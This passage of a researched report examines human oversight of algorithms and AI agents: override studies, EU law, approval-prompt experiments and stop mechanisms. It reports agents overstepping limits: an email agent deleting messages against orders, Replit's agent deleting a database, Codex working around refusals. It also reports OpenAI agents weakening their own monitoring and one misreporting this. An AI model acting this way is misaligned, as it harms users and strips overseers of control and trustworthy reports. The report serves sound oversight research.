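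They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic events. Taking away every judge's right to override would improve decisions on average but lose the judgment of the best judges. A court could instead tell judges how their past overrides turned out, although some outcomes would be unknown to it, as they were to the researchers.

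Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and software shows them a risk score for each. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could also see the caller's account and the family's records, which may have helped them notice that a score did not fit. The study did not measure whether children were safer as a result.

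Cheng and colleagues (2022) later found that workers in the same county also reduced a racial disparity. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children, but with the workers' decisions the gap was 9%. This is a benefit if the county wants similar rates, though it doesn't show that the workers' decisions were accurate.

Laboratory experiments are less favorable to people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. In-Mind reaches a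 similar conclusion from this analysis and from 2025 work by Rieger and colleagues, who explain why people often get less than they could from highly reliable systems.

These experiments set a demanding benchmark, because an agency does not always know whether its staff or its software is better. Software may also be accurate in testing and then break, as it did in Allegheny County. A person who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary days could still be worth having for the day when the scores are wrong. The value of that protection depends on how often the software fails and whether the person notices. The Polish formula raises a different problem, because nobody had measured how accurately it predicted anything.

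Reviewers are also unlikely to improve if they never learn what effect their interventions had. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, but the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before using them and updated the assistant with them only once. New features let the tutors choose conversations that interested them and share comments with one another. This made the work less dull, but the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, because the new features did not show them.

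### When human involvement counts under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Under the first two, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

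An organization can avoid these duties by having a person make the decision, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what that person does. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a paper by the Dutch data protection authority, describes European guidelines under which an organization cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention in nearly the same way. The Dutch authority acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful.

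The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. An agency can therefore come under Article 22 even if someone at a bank signs the refusal.

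The court did not say what counts as "strongly." A low override rate is some evidence of strong reliance but, like a low count of stopped jobs, it has more than one explanation. A regulator would also need to know how long clerks spend on a case, what information they see, and whether they catch planted errors. Polish counselors left more than 99% of profiles unchanged after interviews of about five minutes, which would be hard to present as close scrutiny of the score.

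IPIC falls under British law, so the SCHUFA ruling is not binding on it. But the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adopts a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. The Home Office's assurance that a person considers every recommendation would not be enough on its own to show that the involvement is meaningful.

Token review can also do harm beyond the individual decision by leading people to trust a system more than they should. In-Mind points to strong evidence that people are more willing to accept an AI system if a human is involved. They may assume that the reviewer can explain the result or be persuaded to change it, even when she can do neither.

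### What the AI Act adds, and from when

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions depend on whether a person was really involved. The EU's AI Act also regulates the conditions in which that person works, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit.

Article 14 requires the companies that provide these systems to design them so that a supervisor can understand what they can and cannot do, monitor them, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. The supervisor must also be able to interrupt the systems with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the organizations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

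The act entered into force in August 2024 and originally set August 2, 2026 as the date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but on that timetable Article 26 will not oblige an employment office to support its reviewers until December 2027.

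Even then, none of the three office cases would clearly fall under the act. IPIC is British and NaviHealth is American. Poland's profiling tool applied a fixed formula that officials had written, and the act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only executes rules defined by people. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, applies to automated decisions whether or not the software is AI.

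| Condition | GDPR and its guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Not named | A way to interrupt the system, but no minimum time for a review |
| Sight of the system's state | The reviewer should consider all the relevant data | Named in detail: understanding, monitoring and interpreting the system |
| Retained skill | Competence | Competence and training, but no duty to keep practicing |
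| Spare attention | Not named | Awareness of automation bias, but no limit on caseload |
| Backing from the organization | Authority to change the decision | Authority and "necessary support" |
| Freedom from punishment | Not named | Not named |

Both laws are most explicit about what the reviewer knows and is allowed to do. They do least to address the pressures that mattered in the offices, such as a caseload of 234 people, paperwork for disagreeing with the system, and a target for agreeing with it. A trained Polish counselor with formal authority and a good view of the score could have met most of the criteria in the table and still had five minutes per person. A court could read "necessary support" to include a manageable caseload or protection from a target like NaviHealth's, but the act does not specify either.

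According to Sterz and colleagues, the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents from around the world and called for evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before a government relies on them to do so. Under this proposal, an employment office would have to test its counselors on a sample of wrong profiles, with their usual caseload, before it introduced the software. This resembles the timed drill that US nuclear regulators expect before a plant can rely on a worker. The test would also reveal problems that a list of qualifications cannot, such as a trained reviewer who notices an error but doesn't think correcting it is worth the paperwork.

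Testing alone would not protect a reviewer whose manager dislikes the results. The GDPR already offers a model for such protection. It forbids an organization from dismissing or penalizing its data protection officer, who monitors its compliance with privacy law, for doing the job. The AI Act protects people who report violations of the act, but neither law gives an official similar protection for overriding the software.

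## Do people who approve AI agents' actions catch the bad ones?

A developer who runs an AI agent on her own computer is in some ways freer to override it than a Polish job counselor was to change a profile. An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools, such as running commands or sending email. Before a risky action, many agents show an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse it. The agent waits as long as she likes, refusing takes a keystroke or two, and usually nobody counts her refusals. Even so, people in experiments have approved many actions they had good reason to refuse.

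### What a prompt shows and what happens next

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked Codex to replace one word with another in a file. Codex proposed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement, and searched the file for both words. One option was to allow the script and stop all further prompts about "sed -i", the command that edits the file. A user who chose this option to save time would also give up the chance to check later edits of the same kind.

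If the user allows an action, the program that connects the AI model to her computer carries it out with her access rights. The program then passes the result back to the model, which chooses the next action. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

If an approver refuses an action, the agent often looks for another way to finish the task. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex stopped asking and kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A refusal blocks one action but may not prevent the result that worried the approver.

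Most prompts give her little information, often omitting the reason for the agent's next step and its effects. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), they typically show the raw command on a single line, and some products ask only "Allow this action?" with no context. Even a programmer who can read the command may not know what it will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in setup.py.

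### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how closely people read what they approve. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

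The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have assumed that no command could do damage in a test environment. A developer might check a command more carefully if it touched her employer's live database. Anthropic also had a reason to make human review look unreliable, because it published the result to justify its plan to replace most approval prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check. The article does not list the planted commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated.

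In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the commands are probably safe and an attentive person would approve them too. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, but they may do so because they dislike the approach, without seeing any danger in it. The 39% is evidence that people will refuse a proposal when they have an opinion about it, but not that they are good at spotting harm.

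The 97% also covers only the prompts that people still see. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, or to skip all permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### How well reviewers tell dangerous commands from safe ones

Signal detection theory can separate a reviewer's ability to recognize danger from her reluctance to refuse. As an illustration, treat the testers' 13.6% as the hit rate and the 3% of prompts that ordinary users refuse as the false-alarm rate. Then

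d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) ≈ −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8.

A sensitivity of 0.8 is better than guessing but far below the 2 assumed for the waterworks technician. The criterion lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between the two curves, which is a strong bias toward approval. To catch more of the dangerous commands, a reviewer with this sensitivity would have to refuse many harmless ones.

| Dangerous commands refused | Harmless commands refused |
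|---|---|
| 13.6% | 3% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 80% | 52% |
| 90% | 69% |

The reviewers' bias toward approval may be reasonable. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, their criterion is the best one for someone who thinks approving a dangerous command is about 300 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If a needless refusal wastes a minute, approving a dangerous command is as bad as losing about five hours of work. Someone who could lose a company's customer records should refuse far more often, but with a sensitivity of 0.8 she would refuse so many harmless commands that the agent would soon be useless.

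This estimate is rough because the hits come from paid testers in an artificial setting, while the false alarms come from ordinary users working on their own projects. Some of the 3% were surely justified refusals of unwanted or harmful commands, not false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. Their d′ would be about 1.2 if they refused 1% of them and about 0.5 if they refused 6%.

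### Approval fatigue

People who answer many prompts tend to examine each one less closely, a pattern researchers call approval fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

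The drop could mean that the testers became less willing to refuse anything, or that they almost stopped reading. In the first case, their sensitivity would have stayed at 0.8 and their refusals of harmless commands would have fallen from about 4% to under 1%. In the second, they would have kept refusing 3% of harmless commands while their sensitivity fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. We would need the missing false-alarm figures to tell which happened.

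Fatigue explains only a small part of the low refusal rate, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session. If everyone had refused it as often as the testers who saw it early, the overall refusal rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

But the testers may have brought habits from earlier work. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such habits in 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They compared each person's earlier and later reviews over up to seven months in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and reviewers asked for changes half as often. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth.

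Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust. Approval rates for human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' submissions did not get smaller, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments.

But coding agents also improved during 2025, and better code warrants more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Rising approval rates therefore cannot prove that reviewers were fatigued. A reviewer who checked less may have been sensible, like the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model, who investigates less when her agent's proposals are usually good. Planting a command is a more direct test, since it can at least show that a reviewer has stopped reading.

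### What developers say they do

Salerno and colleagues also surveyed 115 software practitioners, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time. Another said he stopped reading the requests when he had three hours to deliver.

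About 77% of the practitioners surveyed say they check a request more carefully if the agent wants to write or delete something or gain extra privileges, and 64% do so if the request is unexpected. This is a sensible way to handle hundreds of prompts if the dangerous ones look dangerous. But the planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were supposed to look dangerous, and 86% of the testers still approved them. The practitioners may be more careful than the testers, or they may overestimate how careful they are.

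Developers who carefully review their agents' code do not seem to be more careful about approving their agents' actions. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading the finished code carefully cannot make up for approving actions without close review, because the code may contain no trace of a command that copied a password or deleted a backup.

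Developers who knew about the danger were no more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. The survey cannot establish causation, but it gives employers little reason to expect that warning developers about rogue agents will make them read approval prompts.

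Fatigue can also have lasting effects, because some experimental systems learn from a person's past decisions which requests to allow in future. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than a preference. A developer who clicks "allow" 40 times without reading could teach such a system to stop asking her.

### People without a software background

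Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money.

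One group of 34 people approved or refused every action, and they approved 40.3% of the overreach (96 of 238 decisions). Another group of 35 first wrote a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Their rules and decisions together blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first group did, after adjustment for differences between the actions.

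The main reason is that people rarely used the rules to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", which meant they were prompted to decide later, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they saw.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who reviewed every action | Approved by people with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
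| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Some of the difference between the columns may exist because the people most opposed to an action had already chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But this cannot explain why the group with rules blocked less overreach in total, because that figure includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan could not determine why people approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel protected, so they looked less closely at the prompts. The later recruits all went into the group with rules, but the gap was just as large (25 points) among the participants Yan had assigned at random.

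The clearest missed chance to prevent overreach was in the rules on private information. Both actions that involved it were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the assigned tasks. Only ten of the 35 people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because they could not know in advance that every such request would be unwelcome.

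A third group saw prompts only for the ten actions that an AI model had flagged for checking, including all seven cases of overreach. They approved 46% of the overreach, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts, so seeing fewer prompts did not make them noticeably more careful. However, 18 prompts may be too few to tire anybody.

Yan's experiment allows a better estimate of sensitivity than Anthropic's because the hits and false alarms come from the same people. Participants who reviewed every action refused 59.7% of overreaching actions and 5.9% of necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. They also leaned toward approval, as if refusing a necessary action were about twice as bad as approving an overreaching one.

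It is unclear why this sensitivity is so much higher than 0.8. The rarity of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test is probably not the reason, because rarity usually shifts people's criterion and leaves their sensitivity about the same. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, while overreach made up more than a third of the actions here. The plain descriptions may have helped, since "buy a $25 airport lounge pass" takes no training to understand. The first estimate is also rough, which may account for part of the gap.

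Approving overreach is not always an error. Nearly everyone allowed the call to the airport, a small step that might prevent a missed flight, and users are entitled to accept help they did not ask for. Excluding that call, the people who reviewed every action approved 32% of the overreach. The day was also simulated, so nobody's money or messages were at risk. Yan measured whether people kept the assistant to its assigned tasks, not whether they would stop it from doing serious harm.

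Participants felt in control however they supervised the assistant, and the group with rules felt no less in control than the others even though it blocked the least. A company that asked its users whether they felt in control would not learn that one of its designs protected them less.

### Damage that reached people's files

Experiments with planted or scripted actions don't show how often approval fails when people have something to lose. Zhong and colleagues analyzed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of someone finding a way to make them do so. They counted the user's review among the causes in 105 of the reports.

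In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not give enough information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both. So in most cases where review failed, nobody had looked at the action. Approval fatigue may do more harm by leading people to switch prompts off than by making them misread the ones they see. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session.

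Careful reading would not have prevented all the damage. One agent tried to delete a file named "~". In many command lines, that character stands for the user's entire home directory unless a quotation mark or backslash precedes it. The agent used neither and deleted the directory. To prevent this, a reviewer would have had to notice one missing character in an otherwise correct command.

Among the reports where it is known whether the user could repair the damage, 40% involved a permanent loss. Most users whose reaction is known noticed the harm at once, but by then the action was already complete and often could not be reversed.

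The reports cannot provide a failure rate, because people post about a wiped drive but not about thousands of ordinary sessions. They also don't show how many disasters people prevented by refusing an action, because, as with the waterworks, a successful override leaves nothing to report. User review is the last of several defenses, and Zhong and colleagues found other causes more often than poor review. The program around the AI model contributed to 218 of the 290 cases, and the model itself to 168.

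Anthropic found similar evidence in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The share among all sessions must be much lower, because these were selected from those already flagged, but some people who have approval prompts switched on still let serious harm through.

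### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Experienced users increasingly do without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had completed about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or meets an interruption.)

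Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they switch from checking each action in advance to watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If they were just losing interest, they would probably interrupt less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) gives Anthropic's conclusion some support. The 17 experienced developers interviewed for it also set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, and reviewed the result afterwards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. Someone who does all of this could have more influence over the outcome than someone who only clicks "allow" for each action.

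Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than closer oversight. A user who approves every step can already stop the agent at each one, so she has less need to interrupt. When she turns the prompts off, interruptions should rise even if she pays no more attention than before. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that beginners may approve each action simply because that was Claude Code's default. The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published them in February averaged about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even these users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

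Judging by people's reasons for interrupting, a rising interruption rate is mostly evidence of how they steer the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons that Anthropic lists. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or taken the wrong direction, but only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands are rarer than misunderstandings, so we would expect this order even if users were vigilant.

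Whether it is better to watch an agent work than to approve each action depends on the kind of fault. An agent that has misunderstood its task may spend ten minutes writing the wrong code, and a user who notices after three can stop it with little lost. No single approval prompt would have revealed the mistake as clearly. But a command that deletes a directory or sends a password to a stranger may finish in under a second. The user then has formal authority to interrupt but no time to use it, whereas an approval prompt would have held the command back until she answered. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its models take through its public programming interface are irreversible, or about two in every 250.

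Watching also depends on the fault being visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily found faults that made an automatic check fail, but when the code passed the checks, they often missed the fault and still felt confident that they had reviewed the work properly. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the fault and misread it. In earlier interviews, one user said they did not look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working." An experienced user who works this way will interrupt at the right moment when something visibly breaks, but will let through an error that causes no visible failure.

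Users who turned off approval prompts may have lost less protection against dangerous commands than it seems. If they would have refused only one such command in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, they would have approved most of them even with prompts on. It is unknown whether users stop more or fewer dangerous commands by interrupting the agent, because none of these studies planted a dangerous action in a session without prompts and counted how many users stopped it in time.

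## What gives an approver of AI agents real authority

Interrupting an agent protects a user only if the agent then stops. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, let an AI agent called OpenClaw look through her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." According to TechBriefly (2026), it deleted more than 200 emails. She tried to stop it from her phone but could not. She had to run to the computer where the agent was working (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

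The agent had behaved well for weeks on Yue's small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records her explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when software condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep working. Yue noticed the problem, understood it, decided what to do and acted, but her override did not take effect until she reached the machine.

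Yue's approval rule and her orders to stop were both messages, which worked only if the model read and followed them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes relying on such rules as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave." According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent later apologized and told Yue that it would not happen again. That promise gave her no more control than her first instruction had.

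### A stop that does not depend on the model

A dependable stop halts the program that carries out the model's commands, or withdraws the keys that give the agent access to an inbox or database. Once someone withdraws those keys, further deletions fail whatever the model does. The stop also has to cover any other agents the first one has started, and work from wherever the supervisor is likely to be. If an agent deletes two emails a second, it will delete another 120 for every minute the stop takes to work.

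Testing whether an approver can stop an agent during a small job is not enough. A realistic drill for Yue would have used an inbox large enough to cause compaction, with only her phone available.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that every company should have an authorized person who can always pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. He would treat advanced models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control. He would also keep the controls on what a model can access and do outside the model, an idea he traces to a 1970s security principle that a program must not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. Constantin (2026), in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, reports that Nadella also rejects the idea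 that a model provider's assurances relieve a company of responsibility.

Two incidents at OpenAI that month support his case for keeping the controls outside. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents doing routine coding work considered whether to preserve OpenAI's safety monitoring, then took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely told the user it had left the monitor in place. OpenAI thinks this may be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. Whatever the cause, an emergency brake is of little use to someone who never gets the alert that should prompt her to use it. An agent should therefore not have the access needed to change its own monitoring.

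Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, from September 2026, tries to make human override easier by shaping the models' behavior. The 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control and to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). People would rarely need an external way to stop a model that reliably did both, but nobody can yet count on training to produce such a model.

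Nadella's essay does not mention the authorized person's workload, skill or protection from blame. A company could follow all seven of his principles and still give the authority to stop an agent to someone who has 40 other agents to watch and a manager who hates delays.

### Time to refuse and time to undo

Approvers need the most time for irreversible actions. The software should hold these actions until a person answers, and treat silence as a refusal. For other actions, the software can offer a way to undo them instead of waiting. An agent that moves emails to a holding folder for a month, instead of deleting them, gives the user that long to notice a mistake.

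If only 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimates for its own models, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would have to pause only four times, but it is hard to recognize which four. Yan tested an AI classifier that judges from a software tool's description whether the tool can, for example, delete something or spend money. In a simulation with a "never" rule for each kind of action, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When Yan sent the classifier's least confident answers to the user, the share of covered tools that got through fell to 11%, but the share of other tools that were stopped rose to 7%.

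If the original error rates applied to the 500 actions, the agent would make three or four necessary pauses a day and about 20 needless ones. The real error rates could be lower, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, or higher, because she did not test descriptions written to mislead.

Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission requests make clear whether an action is reversible. Their advice comes from interviews and a survey, which can show what developers lack but can't measure how much damage an undo button prevents. Some actions are also less reversible than they look. For example, a company that restores yesterday's copy of a database loses today's orders.

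### What the prompt should say

An office worker would hesitate to approve a prompt that read, "This will email the salary spreadsheet to 212 people outside the company." But the actual command might show only a file path and the name of a mailing list.

The agent is a poor choice to write that plain sentence, because an agent that misunderstands its own action will also misdescribe it. OpenAI's agent gave a false account of what it had done. Separate software can instead run the command on a copy and count what changes. Nadella asks for a similar check after the event, with tamper-proof evidence that people can read and a way to reproduce how an outcome came about without relying on the model's account.

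An approver who has a clear description of an action's effects must still judge whether the action belongs to the task. Even with plain descriptions, people in Yan's experiment approved much of the overreach. Salerno and colleagues suggest distinguishing what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. The system could have the model name the part of the request that an action serves, but a model can nearly always name one. In Yan's simulated day, the assistant proposed reading bank transactions to help with the budget for a trip. It might be better to show the approver the user's original request, word for word, next to the proposed action, so she can see that the request never mentions the bank.

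### Finding the right approver

A request to run a command often raises two questions: whether the command will do what the agent expects, and whether the company wants that. A database engineer may be able to answer only the first. The employer should send each question to someone who can answer it. Sending both questions to two people is less useful, because each may leave the checking to the other, like the co-owners in Aghion and Tirole's model. An approver also needs a way to pass a request she cannot judge to someone else, or she will have to guess.

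An approver will judge better if she knows where the system tends to go wrong. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people from psychology and computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests, which they used to grade themselves. The participants wanted a clear account of their role and some insight into what the AI could do and how it reached its decisions. A record of an agent's past mistakes on similar jobs would give an approver some of this information.

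When an approver stops an agent partway through a task, such as moving files between two systems, a person must also be able to finish the task or reverse it. An employer that gives all such work to agents will slowly lose the people who can do either, just as the pilots who stopped navigating without their computers lost that skill.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The workshop participants had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases. The workshops did not measure how many grading errors each approach caught.

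Showing prompts only for risky actions can reduce the load. In Yan's experiment, people who answered all 18 prompts spent an average of 142 seconds on them, or about 8 seconds a prompt. Those who saw only the ten that a model had flagged spent 120 seconds, or 12 seconds a prompt. The second group did not block more overreach, and the extra time per prompt may mean only that the flagged actions took longer to read.

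Another way is to ask for confirmation at better moments. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who treated deciding when to check within a task as a scheduling problem. The 48 participants preferred confirming at points during the task to confirming only at the end.

A simple example shows why checking an agent's work only at the end is usually too late, and checking it after every step is usually too often. Suppose a job has 100 one-minute steps, each with a 1% chance of going wrong, and an error spoils every later step until somebody checks. A check takes one minute and finds any error, and the agent then redoes the spoiled steps correctly.

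| When the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes of work redone, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| After every ten steps | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Only at the end | 1 | 37 | 38 |

The advantage of the middle row shrinks if checking ten steps takes much longer than checking one, and it disappears if one of the steps cannot be undone. That step needs its own check just before it.

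An agent's work is easiest to reject before it starts, when the agent presents a plan. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But approving a plan gives the user control only if the software holds the agent to it and requires new approval for any action the plan did not include. Questions from the agent can also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites work by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting agents ask users for clarification improved task success by up to 74%.

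Tired users often click "always allow". *Reframing LLM Agent Security* points out that these permissions accumulate and that no product has a principled way to reduce them. It traces one of the best-known agent accidents, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, to settings that gave the agent access to live systems during development work. Permissions that expire when the task ends would at least limit the accumulation.

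### Room to refuse

The approver's manager can undermine all this by expecting the work on time even when she refuses an action. Suppose one in 20 of the actions she reviews is harmful and her sensitivity (d′) is 1.8, as in Yan's experiment. She minds approving a harmful action as much as an hour of extra work, and refusing a sound one as much as three minutes. By the formula used earlier for officials who must explain their rejections, she does best to stop 82% of the harmful actions. If every refusal, right or wrong, also leaves her with 15 minutes of delay to make up, the figure falls to 41%. It returns to 82% if her employer extends the deadline to cover the delay.

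Refusing must also be a workable choice. In the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched a delivery drone get into trouble and had seven seconds to pick one of up to six actions or reject them all. People rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. An approver whose only alternative to "allow" is to leave a customer's website offline is in much the same position. She needs other options, such as letting the agent try the change on a copy of the site or pausing everything until a colleague has reviewed it.

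An approver's refusal should also bind the agent. Salerno and colleagues want permission systems to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out an entire approach. If an approver refuses to let an agent delete a folder, she may object only to that command, or she may object to losing the folder. In the second case, the software should block every other way of getting the same result.

Finally, the employer should not count refusals that prove unnecessary against the approver in performance reviews, just as a no-fault go-around policy protects pilots who abandon a landing. A colleague can review the refused proposal the next day and tell the approver whether she was right, so she learns from the refusal. The danger is that a file of refused proposals makes it easy to rank employees by how often they delay the agents.

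### Letting another model approve the routine actions

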